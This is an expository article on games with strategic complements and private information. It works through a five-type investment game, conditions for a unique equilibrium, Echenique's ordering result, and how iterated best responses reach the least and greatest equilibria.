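# Low-action and high-action equilibria in games with strategic complements and incomplete information

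## Games with strategic complements and private information

In a game with strategic complements, each player gains more from raising their own action when the other players raise theirs. A depositor has more reason to withdraw money from a shaky bank when other depositors are withdrawing, and a manufacturer gains more from an interface standard that other manufacturers already use. Such games often have several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour from which no player would gain by departing alone. Players may all choose low actions in one equilibrium and high actions in another, in each case because the others do the same. Both equilibria can persist even when each player has private information, such as their own costs.

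Game theorists have proposed tests, called refinements, for discarding equilibria that rest on implausible behaviour. No standard refinement favours low or high actions as such. Depending on the payoffs, a refinement may keep only the low equilibrium, only the high one, only one in between, or all of them.

Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, traces the idea of complementarity to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 described one person's activities as complements when more of one raises the marginal value of another. Donald Topkis applied the idea to games in 1979, and Xavier Vives showed how useful it was in economics in papers of 1985 and 1990. The term "strategic complements" comes from Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer (1985). Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, listed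 many economic models with this structure, including models of bank runs, technology adoption, arms races and price competition. In an arms race, a country's marginal return to weapons rises with its rival's stock. In price competition, a firm loses less by raising its price when its competitors raise theirs.

The pattern also appears in data, at least for pricing. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturing by Mary Amiti and colleagues, which found strong complementarities among large firms and none among small ones.

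### An investment game with five types

An invented game illustrates the definitions. Two players decide simultaneously whether to invest in a venture. Staying out (action 0) pays 0. Investing (action 1) pays t − 1, plus 1 if the other player invests too. The number t is the player's *type*. In general, a type is whatever a player knows privately, and it may affect the player's payoffs, beliefs about the others, or both.

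The payoffs have the same form as those of a partnership game that the economist Muhamet Yildiz uses in his lecture notes, Yildiz, in *Global Games*. There a single number plays the part of t for both players, and in the simplest version both know it. Here each player has a separate t and sees only their own. Chance draws the two types independently from the same list of five:

| Type t | Probability | Payoff from investing if the other invests | Payoff from investing if the other stays out |
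|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A player's *belief* is a probability distribution over the other players' types, given the player's own type. Because the draws are independent, every type in this game has the same belief, shown in the second column of the table. Independence is a simplification that many models do not make. In an adoption game that Vives analyses, each player's type is a private cost of adopting a new technology, and costs are normally distributed and positively correlated. Suppose the average cost is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.5. A player whose own cost is 0.1 then expects another player's cost to be 0.3, while a player whose cost is 0.9 expects 0.7. The first player has reason to adopt both because its own cost is low and because other players'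 costs are probably low too.

A *strategy* is a plan that assigns an action to every type. It includes types the player does not have because the other player does not know which type they face, and so has to weigh what each possible type would do. With two actions and five types, there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies. They range from "never invest" to "always invest" and include strange ones such as "invest only at 0.15".

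Now take a player of type t, and let p be the probability that the other player invests. The other player's plan determines p: one simply adds up the probabilities of the types that invest under it. Investing pays t with probability p and t − 1 with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays

p·t + (1 − p)(t − 1) = t − 1 + p.

This average is the *interim payoff*, a type's expected payoff from an action given its beliefs and the others' strategies. Staying out has an interim payoff of 0, so a type invests when t + p exceeds 1 and may do either when t + p equals 1. To invest, a player of type 0.5 needs at least a 0.5 chance that the other will invest, type 0.15 needs at least 0.85, and type 0.85 needs at least 0.15.

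A *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* consists of one strategy for each player, such that almost every type plays a best response to the others' strategies. "Almost every" means all types except a set of probability zero. This exception matters only when there is a continuum of types, so in the five-type game all five types play best responses.

Some profiles fail this test. Suppose both players plan to invest only at type 1.2. Then p = 0.2, and a player of type 0.85 would earn 0.85 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.05 by investing. That is more than 0, so a player of this type should invest rather than stay out as planned. Suppose instead that both plan to invest at every type except −0.2. Then p = 0.8, and a player of type 0.15 would earn −0.05 by investing, so a player of this type should stay out. Several other profiles pass.

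### Complementarity as a formula

Write u(a, b) for a player's payoff when that player takes action a and the other takes action b. The payoff has *increasing differences* in the two actions if, whenever a′ > a and b′ > b,

u(a′, b′) − u(a, b′) ≥ u(a′, b) − u(a, b).

A game has strategic complements when, for every player, the gain from moving up from a to a′ is at least as large when the other player takes the high action as when the other player takes the low action. In the investment game, the gain is t when the other player takes the high action and t − 1 when the other player takes the low action.

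Increasing differences can also hold between a player's action and the player's own type. They do in the investment game, where the gain from investing, t − 1 + b, rises with the player's type t, so higher types have a stronger incentive to invest. An equilibrium in which higher types take weakly higher actions is a *monotone equilibrium*.

When payoffs are smooth, we can check for strategic complements by confirming that the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂a∂b is never negative. Milgrom and Roberts apply this check to a model of traders who search for partners. A trader's payoff is a positive constant α times their own effort times the total effort of the others, minus the cost of their effort. The cross-derivative is α, whatever the shape of the cost function. Much of the method's appeal is that costs need not be convex and actions can be discrete.

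Actions remain strategic complements when players have private information. Suppose the opponent's plan changes so that one of the opponent's types takes a higher action. By increasing differences, a player's gain from raising their own action against that type does not fall. The interim gain is an average of these gains over the opponent's types, weighted by the player's beliefs, which do not depend on anyone's plan, so it does not fall either. In the investment game, if the opponent switches from "invest only at 1.2" to "invest everywhere except at −0.2", then p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the interim gain from investing at type 0.5 rises from −0.3 to 0.3. Vives and Vravosinos credit the general result to Vives's 1990 work. The result allowed Milgrom and Roberts to say that their search model and their arms race keep their structure when search costs or weapons costs are private.

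Things get more complicated when an action has several parts, for instance a price and an advertising budget. Then two actions x and x′ may not be comparable, since one can be higher in the first part and lower in the second. Their *join*, written x ∨ x′, takes the larger value in each part, and their *meet*, x ∧ x′, takes the smaller. A payoff f is *supermodular* in the player's own action if

f(x ∨ x′) + f(x ∧ x′) ≥ f(x) + f(x′).

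The condition means that raising one part of a player's action never reduces the gain from raising another. If a new machine alone adds 1 to profit, training alone adds 1, and the two together add 3, then 3 + 0 ≥ 1 + 1 and the condition holds. When actions are single numbers, the join and meet of two actions are those same two actions, so the condition always holds. In a *supermodular game*, each player's payoff has increasing differences between that player's action and the others' actions, and is supermodular in the player's own action.

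The second requirement, supermodularity, rules out cases where increasing differences hold but a rise in a rival's action lowers one of a player's best choices. *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver, 2023) gives an example in which someone chooses x and y to maximise 3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y². Raising t, which could be a rival's action, increases the marginal value of both x and y, so increasing differences hold. But because of the term (x + y)², raising either x or y reduces the marginal value of the other. When t goes from 1 to 2, the best x rises from 0.5 to about 1.33, while the best y falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 because the increase in x lowers the marginal value of y by more than the increase in t raises it.

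### Single crossing, and what averaging does to it

A weaker condition, *single crossing*, often suffices. Increasing differences require that the gain from a higher action never shrink as the other variable rises. Single crossing requires only that the gain never go from positive to zero or negative, or from zero to negative. For example, if moving to the higher action is worth 5 to a low type and 1 to a high type, increasing differences fail because the gain shrinks, but single crossing holds because the high type still prefers the higher action.

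*Quasi-supermodularity* is weaker than supermodularity. It requires that if x is at least as good as x ∧ x′, then x ∨ x′ is at least as good as x′, and likewise with "better than" in both places. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) develops the general theory of quasi-supermodularity and the single crossing property. Both conditions are ordinal, meaning that they depend only on how a player ranks outcomes and not on the size of the differences.

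Some pricing games lack increasing differences when payoffs are measured as profits but have them when payoffs are measured as the logarithm of profits. Taking logarithms does not change which price is best when competitors' prices are known, so Milgrom and Roberts could apply the theory to the transformed game and carry the conclusions back to the original game.

Taking logarithms of profits is much less safe with private information, because players then compare average payoffs, and the average of the logarithms can rank two prices differently from the average profit. Single crossing has the same weakness, as John Quah and Bruno Strulovici explain in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (2012). Suppose a player faces one of two opponents with equal probability. Against the first, moving to the higher action gains the player 5 if their type is low and 1 if it is high. Against the second,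 it loses 3 for either type. Each case satisfies single crossing, but on average moving up gains the low type 1 and loses the high type 1, so only the low type prefers the higher action. Increasing differences is preserved under averaging, because if the gain from moving up does not fall with type against either opponent, the average gain does not fall with type.

In games of private information, increasing differences are a more dependable assumption than single crossing, but also a more restrictive one. Quah and Strulovici point out that a risk-averse player may well violate increasing differences even when the money payoffs satisfy them. They also give a condition on how the individual gains relate to each other under which averaging preserves single crossing.

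### Which way is up

Defining a least or greatest equilibrium requires an order on strategies as well as on actions. Usually, one strategy is higher than another if it gives every type at least as high an action, though Vives lets the comparison fail on a set of types with probability zero. Many pairs of strategies are not comparable. In the investment game, "invest only at 0.15" is neither higher nor lower than "invest only at 1.2". Their join is to invest only at those two types, and their meet is never to invest. Only six of the 32 strategies are monotone in type, meaning that they prescribe investing at exactly the types above some cutoff, and any two of those six are comparable.

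In the *least equilibrium*, every type of every player takes an action no higher than in any other equilibrium, and in the *greatest equilibrium*, every type of every player takes an action no lower. These two are called the *extremal* equilibria.

A game does not determine which action is the higher one. A bank run, for example, is the high equilibrium if withdrawing is labeled the higher action, and the low equilibrium if leaving money in the bank is. Switching the labels does not change the depositors, their payoffs or their information.

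Relabelling does not destroy the complementarity either, so long as it applies to everybody. Rearrange the inequality for increasing differences as

u(a′, b′) + u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) + u(a, b′).

Swapping a with a′ and b with b′ leaves the inequality unchanged. Reversing the order on actions for all players therefore preserves strategic complements and turns the least equilibrium into the greatest. (Keeping the plans increasing in type requires reversing the order on types as well.) So a refinement stated purely in terms of payoffs and probabilities cannot systematically select low equilibria, because it would have to select different equilibria under the two orders even though its definition does not depend on the order.

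The five-type game shows this especially clearly because swapping the two actions leaves its incentives unchanged. The gain from staying out instead of investing is 1 − t − b. Let s = 1 − t, and let c be 1 if the other player stays out and 0 otherwise. The gain is then s − 1 + c, which has the same form as the gain from investing. The type distribution is also unchanged, because −0.2 is as likely as 1.2, 0.15 is as likely as 0.85, and 0.5 maps to itself. Any criterion that depends only on what players gain or lose by changing their own actions must therefore keep both the least and greatest equilibria or neither. The symmetry does not extend to welfare, since a player who invests is better off when the other invests, while a player who stays out gets 0 regardless.

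Reversing the order for only one player, by contrast, turns complements into substitutes and vice versa. In a duopoly where firms choose quantities, more output from one firm typically makes extra output less profitable for the other. If the order is reversed for one firm, so that "higher" means "produces less", the game has strategic complements. This doesn't work with three firms, because reversing the order for firm 3 makes its action a complement to those of firms 1 and 2 but leaves those two firms' actions as substitutes for each other. The choice of variable can also matter. Milgrom and Roberts's multi-period arms race is supermodular when strategies are ordered by the stock of weapons held in each period, but not when they are ordered by the amount of new investment.

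Vives and Vravosinos call the order on actions "a modeling choice of the researcher", and they relay Federico Echenique's warning that if modellers may choose the order after finding the equilibria, most games count as games of strategic complements and the label has little predictive value. The label is informative when the order is natural and chosen in advance, as with investing and staying out.

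### Dominated actions and strict equilibria

An action is *strictly dominated* at a type if some other action, or some random mixture of actions, gives that type a higher interim payoff against every strategy of the others. In the investment game, investing is strictly dominated at type −0.2 because it loses at least 0.2. Staying out is strictly dominated at type 1.2 because investing pays at least 0.2. At the three types in between, neither action is dominated, and the right choice depends on p.

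Mixtures matter because they can dominate an action that no single alternative dominates. Suppose one action always gives a payoff of 2, a second gives 5 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, and a third gives 0 when the second gives 5 and 5 when the second gives 0. Neither alternative is always better than the first action, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 2.5 whatever the opponent does.

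An action is *weakly dominated* at a type if some other action or mixture never does worse and does better against at least one strategy of the others. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2025) defines both notions type by type, as here, so an action can be dominated for one type but not for another. None of the five types in the investment game has an action that is weakly but not strictly dominated, but two types just outside the list, t = 0 and t = 1, would. At t = 0 investing yields −1 + p, which is below 0 unless the other player is certain to invest, when it equals 0, so investing is weakly dominated by staying out. At t = 1 investing yields p, so staying out is weakly dominated by investing.

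A rational player never uses a strictly dominated action, so no type does so in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, except possibly on a set of types with probability zero. Weakly dominated actions, however, can be best responses. In Yildiz's version of the game, both players have the same t and both know it. When t = 0, a player who expects the other to invest gets 0 from either investing or staying out. Both investing is therefore an equilibrium, even though investing never does better than staying out and can do worse.

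This equilibrium is not *strict*. In a strict equilibrium, every type would lose by any change of action. In the same game with t = 0.5, both players investing is a strict equilibrium, since a player who dropped out would give up 0.5. Both staying out is also strict, since a player who invested alone would lose 0.5. At t = 0, only both staying out remains strict, and at t = 1, only both investing does.

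## Why several equilibria can exist at once

When both players know that t = 0.5, both investing and both staying out are equilibria, because each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do. With private types, each player instead assigns a probability p to the other investing. Expectations and actions still reinforce each other, because a higher p makes investing worthwhile for more types, which in turn raises p.

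### Checking the five-type game

In the five-type game, a player of type t gains t − 1 + p from investing, where p is the probability that the other player invests. In an equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, the types that choose to invest when they face p must have a total probability of p. Three values of p meet this condition.

| Type t | Probability | Gain from investing at p = 0.3 | Gain at p = 0.5 | Gain at p = 0.7 |
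|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

At p = 0.3, only the top two types gain from investing, and their probabilities add up to 0.3. At p = 0.7, type 0.5 also gains, and the probabilities of the top three types add up to 0.7. At p = 0.5, type 0.5 is indifferent and may randomise. If it invests half the time, the total probability of investing is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

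There are no other equilibria, even if the two players use different strategies. Type 1.2 always invests and type −0.2 never does, so each player invests with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Type 0.85 invests because it needs the other player to invest with a probability of only 0.15, while type 0.15 stays out because it needs 0.85. Equilibria can therefore differ only in what type 0.5 does. If one player invests more than half the time at this type, the other strictly prefers to invest at it, and then so does the first. If one player invests less than half the time, the same reasoning leads both to stay out. In the only remaining case, both players invest at this type exactly half the time.

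The equilibrium at p = 0.5 is fragile. Suppose the other player, at type 0.5, invests 51% of the time instead of 50%. Then p is 0.504, and a player of type 0.5 gains 0.004 by investing, so the best response is to invest with certainty. In the other two equilibria, every type would lose at least 0.15 by switching, so a small change in p changes no one's choice.

A player who does not yet know their type expects to earn 0.115 in the low equilibrium, 0.175 in the middle one and 0.315 in the high one. No type does worse in the high equilibrium than in the low one, and the top three types do better. The low equilibrium still holds, because a player of type 0.5 who invests while the other player sticks to the low plan loses 0.2.

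### The cutoff equation

A continuum of types shows how far these equilibria depend on the large probability of type 0.5. Suppose the two players' types are independent draws from a distribution with density f, and let F(x) be the probability that a type is at most x. Investing gives a player of type t a payoff of t − c, plus b if the other player invests, where b is positive. The five-type game had b = 1 and c = 1.

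Because the draws are independent, a player's own type reveals nothing about the other player. The gain from investing, t − c + bp, therefore rises one for one with t. It follows that the best response to any strategy, however strange, is a cutoff: invest above some type and stay out below it. If the other player uses the cutoff x, they invest with probability 1 − F(x), and the indifferent type is

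r(x) = c − b(1 − F(x)).

In a symmetric equilibrium both players use the same cutoff, so x = r(x), or

x = c − b(1 − F(x)).

A solution below the lowest possible type means that everyone invests, and a solution above the highest possible type means that nobody does.

We can consider only symmetric equilibria here because both players must have the same cutoff. Suppose player 1 had a higher cutoff than player 2. Player 2 would then face the more reluctant opponent, and so should have a cutoff at least as high as player 1's, a contradiction. Vives and Vravosinos note more generally that a symmetric supermodular game has a unique equilibrium if and only if it has a unique symmetric one.

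To count the solutions, consider how r(x) changes with x. If the other player raises their cutoff by a small amount d, the probability that they invest falls by about f(x)d. This lowers the gain from investing by b·f(x)·d, so one's own cutoff must rise by that much. The slope of r is therefore b·f(x), and the difference x − r(x) has slope 1 − b·f(x). If

b·f(x) < 1 for every x,

the difference always increases. It is negative for very low x and positive for very high x, so it equals zero exactly once, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

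Multiple equilibria require the best response to have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Ciccone and Costain (2004) state in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities* that the average slope of the best response between any two equilibria is exactly 1, because the best response rises by the whole distance between them.

The condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. If b = 2, c = 4 and types lie between 0 and 1 with a density of 1, then b·f is 2. But investing loses money for every type whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

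### Two games with uniform types

We compare a game with strong complementarity to one with weak complementarity. In both, types are uniform on [0, 1], so their density is 1 there.

| | b = 2, c = 1.5 | b = 0.5, c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| b times the density | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gain to type 0 from investing if the other always invests | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Gain to type 1 from investing if the other never invests | −0.5 | 0.25 |
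| Gain to type 0.5 from investing if the other uses cutoff 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, "everyone invests" is an equilibrium because even the least eager type wants to invest if the other player always invests. "Nobody invests" is also an equilibrium because even the most eager type stays out if the other player never invests. The cutoff 0.5 gives a third equilibrium. In the second game, the least eager type would stay out even if the other player always invested, and the most eager type would invest even if the other player never did. This rules out the first two equilibria and leaves only the cutoff 0.5.

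The cutoff 0.5 is an equilibrium in both games, but it is unstable in the first and stable in the second. If the other player's cutoff is 0.6 instead, the best response is 0.7 in the first game and 0.55 in the second. The strong complementarity in the first game doubles the deviation from 0.5, while the weak complementarity in the second halves it.

### How much private information it takes

Private information alone does not rule out multiple equilibria. In the earlier example with b = c = 1, both investing and both staying out are strict equilibria if both players know that t = 0.5. If each player instead has a private type, drawn independently from a uniform distribution centred on 0.5 with width w = 0.2, types run from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest type still gains 0.4 by investing when everyone invests, and the highest type would lose 0.4 by investing when nobody does. Both equilibria therefore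 survive, even though neither player knows the other's type.

Both equilibria continue to exist as w grows, until w = 1, when the lowest type is 0 and the highest is 1. At that point the cutoff equation reduces to x = x, so every cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. When w is above 1, the density is below 1 and the only equilibrium cutoff is 0.5.

A similar condition holds when types are normally distributed. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, study a large population choosing between two actions. A player's gain from the second action is the player's own type plus a term that depends on how many others choose it. They show that if types are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, equilibrium is unique if σ > k/√(2π), where k is the most that the second term can vary. In the investment game k = b, and a normal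 density peaks at 1/(σ√(2π)), so the condition is again b·f < 1.

With b = c = 1 and an average type of 0.5, the standard deviation must exceed about 0.4 for the equilibrium to be unique. If it is 0.2, there are three equilibria, with cutoffs of about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. A player invests about 99.3% of the time in the equilibrium with the lowest cutoff and 0.7% in the one with the highest, so private information has barely changed the two equilibria of the game with known payoffs.

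A standard deviation of 0.4 is a lot in this game. It puts about 21% of types outside the interval from 0 to 1, where one action is best whatever the other player does. Mason and Valentinyi acknowledge that their approach typically needs large departures from complete information. (Highly correlated signals are another matter, since there a little noise can be enough.)

### The general condition

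Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, extend the argument beyond this simple payoff. With two players and two actions, suppose that a player's interim gain from the higher action rises with their own type at a rate of at least φ₁, whatever the opponent does, and that moving the opponent's cutoff changes this gain by at most φ₂ times the distance moved. Then the player's best cutoff moves by at most φ₂/φ₁ times as far as the opponent's. If φ₂ < φ₁, the best responses to two different strategy profiles are always closer together than the profiles themselves. Two distinct equilibria therefore cannot exist, because each would be a best response to itself and the distance between them would not shrink.

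In the investment game, φ₁ is 1 and φ₂ is b times the highest value of the density. For games with more actions and players, as long as payoffs vary smoothly enough with actions, Mason and Valentinyi give a condition that can be checked from payoffs and beliefs:

δ > ιω + νκ.

Here δ is the minimum rate at which a player's own type raises the gain from a higher action. κ is an upper limit on how much the opponents' actions can change that gain, and ν is an upper limit on the density of an opponent's type, so the product νκ corresponds to b·f. The product ιω accounts for dependence between types. ι measures how strongly a player's own type changes their beliefs about the others, and ω is an upper limit on the size of the gain. Types in the investment game are independent, so ι = 0 and the condition becomes 1 > b·f.

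The condition doesn't require strategic complementarity, so it also covers games in which players want to do less when others do more, such as quantity competition among many firms.

The two authors count it as an advantage that they need not assume any type has a dominant action, but in the investment game the slope condition already implies that some type has one, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. The types without a dominant action lie between c − b and c, an interval of length b, which cannot contain all the types if the density stays below 1/b. The converse fails, since the five-type game has types with dominant actions at both ends and still has three equilibria.

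### What counts as spread

The uniqueness condition requires the density to be low everywhere, and a high variance does not guarantee this. In one of Mason and Valentinyi's examples, firms choose quantities and their marginal costs follow a lognormal distribution with a parameter σ. Raising σ flattens the density at first but eventually concentrates it near zero cost. The condition therefore fails when σ is very small or very large, and holds in between if demand is not too sensitive to quantity.

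Any positive probability on a single type, however small, violates the condition. If type 0.5 in the five-type game has a probability of only 0.02, with the rest divided equally between the two types below it and the two above, there are still three equilibria, but the probabilities of investing are 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51. A modeller who cares about large differences in behaviour can ignore this kind of multiplicity. For choices between two actions, Ciccone and Costain show that the further apart two equilibria are, the more tightly players must cluster at some point in the distribution.

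They also show that the result depends on the choice being binary. When players choose from a continuous range and nobody is at its limits, greater variation in their characteristics can make feedback stronger. Their example is a model of industrialisation in which a worker's labour supply to manufacturing depends on personal productivity z and on how much labour others supply. For one set of parameters, each worker's labour is proportional to z². If everyone has z = 1, the average of z² is 1. If half have z = 0.5 and half have z = 1.5, average productivity is unchanged, but the average of z² is 1.25. The average response to other people's labour is then 25% larger, and so is its slope.

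So heterogeneity does not always remove multiple equilibria. Ciccone and Costain's game has full information and a continuum of players, but the private-information version for binary choices works in much the same way if types are independent. With binary choices, heterogeneity limits feedback because it leaves few players close to switching. A player with a continuous choice can respond without being close to switching.

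### Private information preserves the structure

This is to be expected, because Vives showed that actions remain strategic complements when players have private information. As Milgrom and Roberts report his result, adding private information about payoff parameters to a family of supermodular games produces another supermodular game.

The result does not imply multiplicity, since both uniform games are supermodular but only one has several equilibria. Private information can weaken the feedback, for example when types are widely spread, but it does not reverse its direction.

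Private information is sometimes part of the feedback. Milgrom and Roberts cite Steven Shavell's model of pretrial negotiation, in which a plaintiff knows the damages it can expect to win and decides whether to reveal them. The plaintiff's strategy is the highest damages at which it stays silent, and the defendant's strategy is the settlement to offer a silent plaintiff. A generous offer makes silence attractive to plaintiffs with larger claims. When they stay silent, the defendant has more to gain from a generous offer because the offer is more likely to prevent a lawsuit.

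### Echenique's converse

Strong complementarity can produce several equilibria. Echenique (2001) proves a near-converse in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, showing that any game with at least two pure-strategy equilibria (equilibria without randomisation) has strategic complementarities under some ordering of the strategies.

To prove this, we choose two equilibria, rank one below every other strategy profile and the other above every other profile, and leave all remaining pairs unranked. Whenever one profile is lower than another, either the lower one is the bottom equilibrium or the higher one is the top equilibrium. Both equilibria are best responses to themselves, and no profile is below the bottom one or above the top one. In either case, then, moving from the lower profile to the higher one allows best responses to rise or stay the same, as Echenique's definition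 requires.

This is a much weaker notion of complementarity than increasing differences. It concerns best responses and does not restrict the payoffs behind them. When a player has several best responses, only some of them need to move in the right direction. The order need not reflect which strategies are close to each other. It ranks whole profiles, so it need not rank each player's actions. For example, reversing the order for one firm could not turn a three-firm quantity game into a game of complements. But if such a game has two pure equilibria, Echenique's construction works because it does not have to rank any individual firm's outputs.

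The most serious limitation is that one must know two equilibria before constructing the order, so the order cannot help to find them. Its bounds on behaviour are also uninformative, because every profile lies between the lowest and the highest.

A cleverer order could not do better in general, as Echenique shows with a two-action coordination game in which both players want to match. The best response to the mismatched profile (A, B) is (B, A), and vice versa. If one were ranked below the other, increasing best responses would have to preserve that ranking, but swapping the profiles reverses it. The two profiles must therefore be unranked, and the only way to complete the order is to put one matching equilibrium at the bottom and the other at the top.

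Milgrom and Roberts acknowledged that the lowest and highest strategies in a game may both be equilibria. This happens in the uniform game with b = 2, under the natural order, so knowing that the game has complementarities does not rule out any strategy. The game also has complementarities with b = 0.5, but b is then small enough relative to the density that there is only one equilibrium. Predicting a single equilibrium therefore requires information about payoffs and types beyond the fact that the game has complementarities.

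Some games lack complementarities even under Echenique's definition. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. No order gives this game complementarities, because its best responses cycle and it has no pure equilibrium. Echenique shows that, with some technical qualifications, a game with a unique pure equilibrium has a suitable order exactly when repeated best responses starting from any other profile never lead back to that profile.

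The choice of order is more limited if the order must also predict how the equilibrium changes. Suppose raising a subsidy moves the equilibrium from e to e′, and a modeller wants an order in which the increase raises both the equilibrium and every best response. If the best response to some other profile is e′ before the increase and e after it, no such order exists, because e would have to be both lower and higher than e′.

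## The least and greatest equilibria and how iterated best responses reach them

In a game with strategic complements, iterated best responses reach the least equilibrium when every type of every player starts at its lowest action. In each round, all types simultaneously switch to their best responses to the current profile, taking the lowest if there are several. The process stops when no type changes its action. To reach the greatest equilibrium, every type starts at its highest action and takes its highest best response in each round.

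In the five-type investment game, a player of type t gains from investing when t + p exceeds 1, where p is the probability that the other player invests. The lowest action is staying out, so the procedure starts at p = 0.

| Round | p, starting from the bottom | Types that gain from investing | p, starting from the top | Types that gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 1.2 |
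| 1 | 0.2 | 0.85, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.85, 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.85, 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.85, 1.2 |

If the iteration starts with nobody investing, type 1.2 invests first, because it would do so even if nobody else did. This raises p to 0.2, which is enough for type 0.85 to invest too. The iteration then stops at p = 0.3, because no other type wants to invest. If it starts with everybody investing, type −0.2 drops out first, type 0.15 follows, and the iteration stops at p = 0.7. These are the low and high equilibria found earlier by checking cases.

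The rule for ties can determine whether the procedure finds the least equilibrium. In Yildiz's version of the game, suppose both players know that t = 1. If neither invests, each is indifferent between investing and staying out. The lowest best response is to stay out, so the procedure stops immediately at the least equilibrium. With the highest best response, both players would switch to investing, passing over the least equilibrium.

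### Why the procedure works

L(x) denotes the profile in which every type plays its lowest best response to the profile x. With finitely many actions on a single scale, a lowest best response exists. When actions have several parts, supermodularity guarantees one. If a and a′ are both best responses, the payoffs from their join and meet sum to at least the payoffs from a and a′, which is twice the maximum payoff. The join and meet must therefore also be best responses, and the meet of all the best responses is the lowest.

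**L never reverses the order of two profiles.** Take two profiles x ≤ y, and suppose that some type's lowest best response is a against x but a lower action b against y. Because b lies below the lowest best response to x, moving from b up to a brings a strict gain against x. By increasing differences, the gain is at least as large against y. But then b is not a best response to y, a contradiction. So L(x) ≤ L(y). (If actions have several parts, the same argument works with a ∧ b in place of b, plus one use of supermodularity.)

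**The sequence never falls.** Let x₀ be the lowest profile, x₁ = L(x₀), x₂ = L(x₁) and so on. Since x₀ is the lowest profile, x₁ ≥ x₀. Applying L to both sides gives x₂ ≥ x₁, then x₃ ≥ x₂, and so on. With finitely many types and actions, the sequence must eventually stop changing, because every round before that raises at least one type's action. The five-type game has ten types across the two players, each with two actions, so at most ten rounds can change the profile.

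The iteration stops at a point x where L(x) = x. Every type is then already playing a best response to the others' strategies, so x is an equilibrium.

**No equilibrium is lower.** Let e be any equilibrium. Then x₀ ≤ e. If xₖ ≤ e for some round k, then L(xₖ) ≤ L(e) ≤ e, where the last inequality holds because e gives every type a best response and L(e) gives every type its lowest one. So every profile in the sequence, including the one where it stops, is at most e. This also holds if e involves randomisation, as in the middle equilibrium at p = 0.5, because each action that a type mixes over is itself a best response.

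Reversing the order of all actions turns this argument into a proof for the greatest equilibrium. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) gives a version of the argument for finite Bayesian games that also covers a kind of biased reasoning discussed below.

### When the rounds never end

With a continuum of types, the procedure may go on forever. In the uniform game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.75, the best response to a cutoff of x is a cutoff of 0.25 + 0.5x. If nobody invests at the start, the cutoffs are 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. If everybody invests at the start, they are 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. Each round halves the distance to the equilibrium cutoff of 0.5, but neither sequence reaches it. In the other uniform game, with b = 2 and c = 1.5, both starting points are equilibria, so the procedure stops immediately.

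An infinite rising sequence of strategies still has a limit if actions have an upper bound, but the proof needs continuity to show that this limit is an equilibrium. In each round, a type's new action does at least as well as any alternative against the others' previous strategies. If payoffs vary continuously as those strategies approach their limit, the comparison still holds at the limit. Milgrom and Roberts therefore assume that each player's payoff is continuous in the others' strategies along rising and falling sequences. They assume less about the player's own strategy, allowing the payoff to jump up at the limit but not down.

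Iterated best responses can converge to a limit that is not an equilibrium. For example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each player's payoff is minus the squared distance between their number and a target that depends on the other's choice b. The target is 0.25 + 0.5b if b is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The game has strategic complements because the target never falls as b rises. Starting from 0, the best responses are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, with a limit of 0.5. But the best response to 0.5 is 1, so it is not an equilibrium for both players to choose 0.5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 1.

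Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium here without requiring continuity. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If f maps a complete lattice to itself and preserves order, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then f has a fixed point, where f(x) = x. The smallest fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all the points where f(x) ≤ x.

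To see why, call this bound m. For any x with f(x) ≤ x, we have m ≤ x and hence f(m) ≤ f(x) ≤ x. So f(m) is also a lower bound, and f(m) ≤ m because m is the greatest one. Applying f again gives f(f(m)) ≤ f(m), so f(m) is one of the points that m bounds from below. Hence m ≤ f(m), and therefore f(m) = m. In the target game, the best response is no higher than x only when x = 1, so the smallest fixed point is 1.

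Tarski's theorem gives no method for finding the points where f(x) ≤ x other than checking every profile. Iterating best responses computes the equilibrium but requires continuity. In the target game, restarting the iteration from its limit of 0.5 would also reach 1 in the next round, but other discontinuous games may need many restarts.

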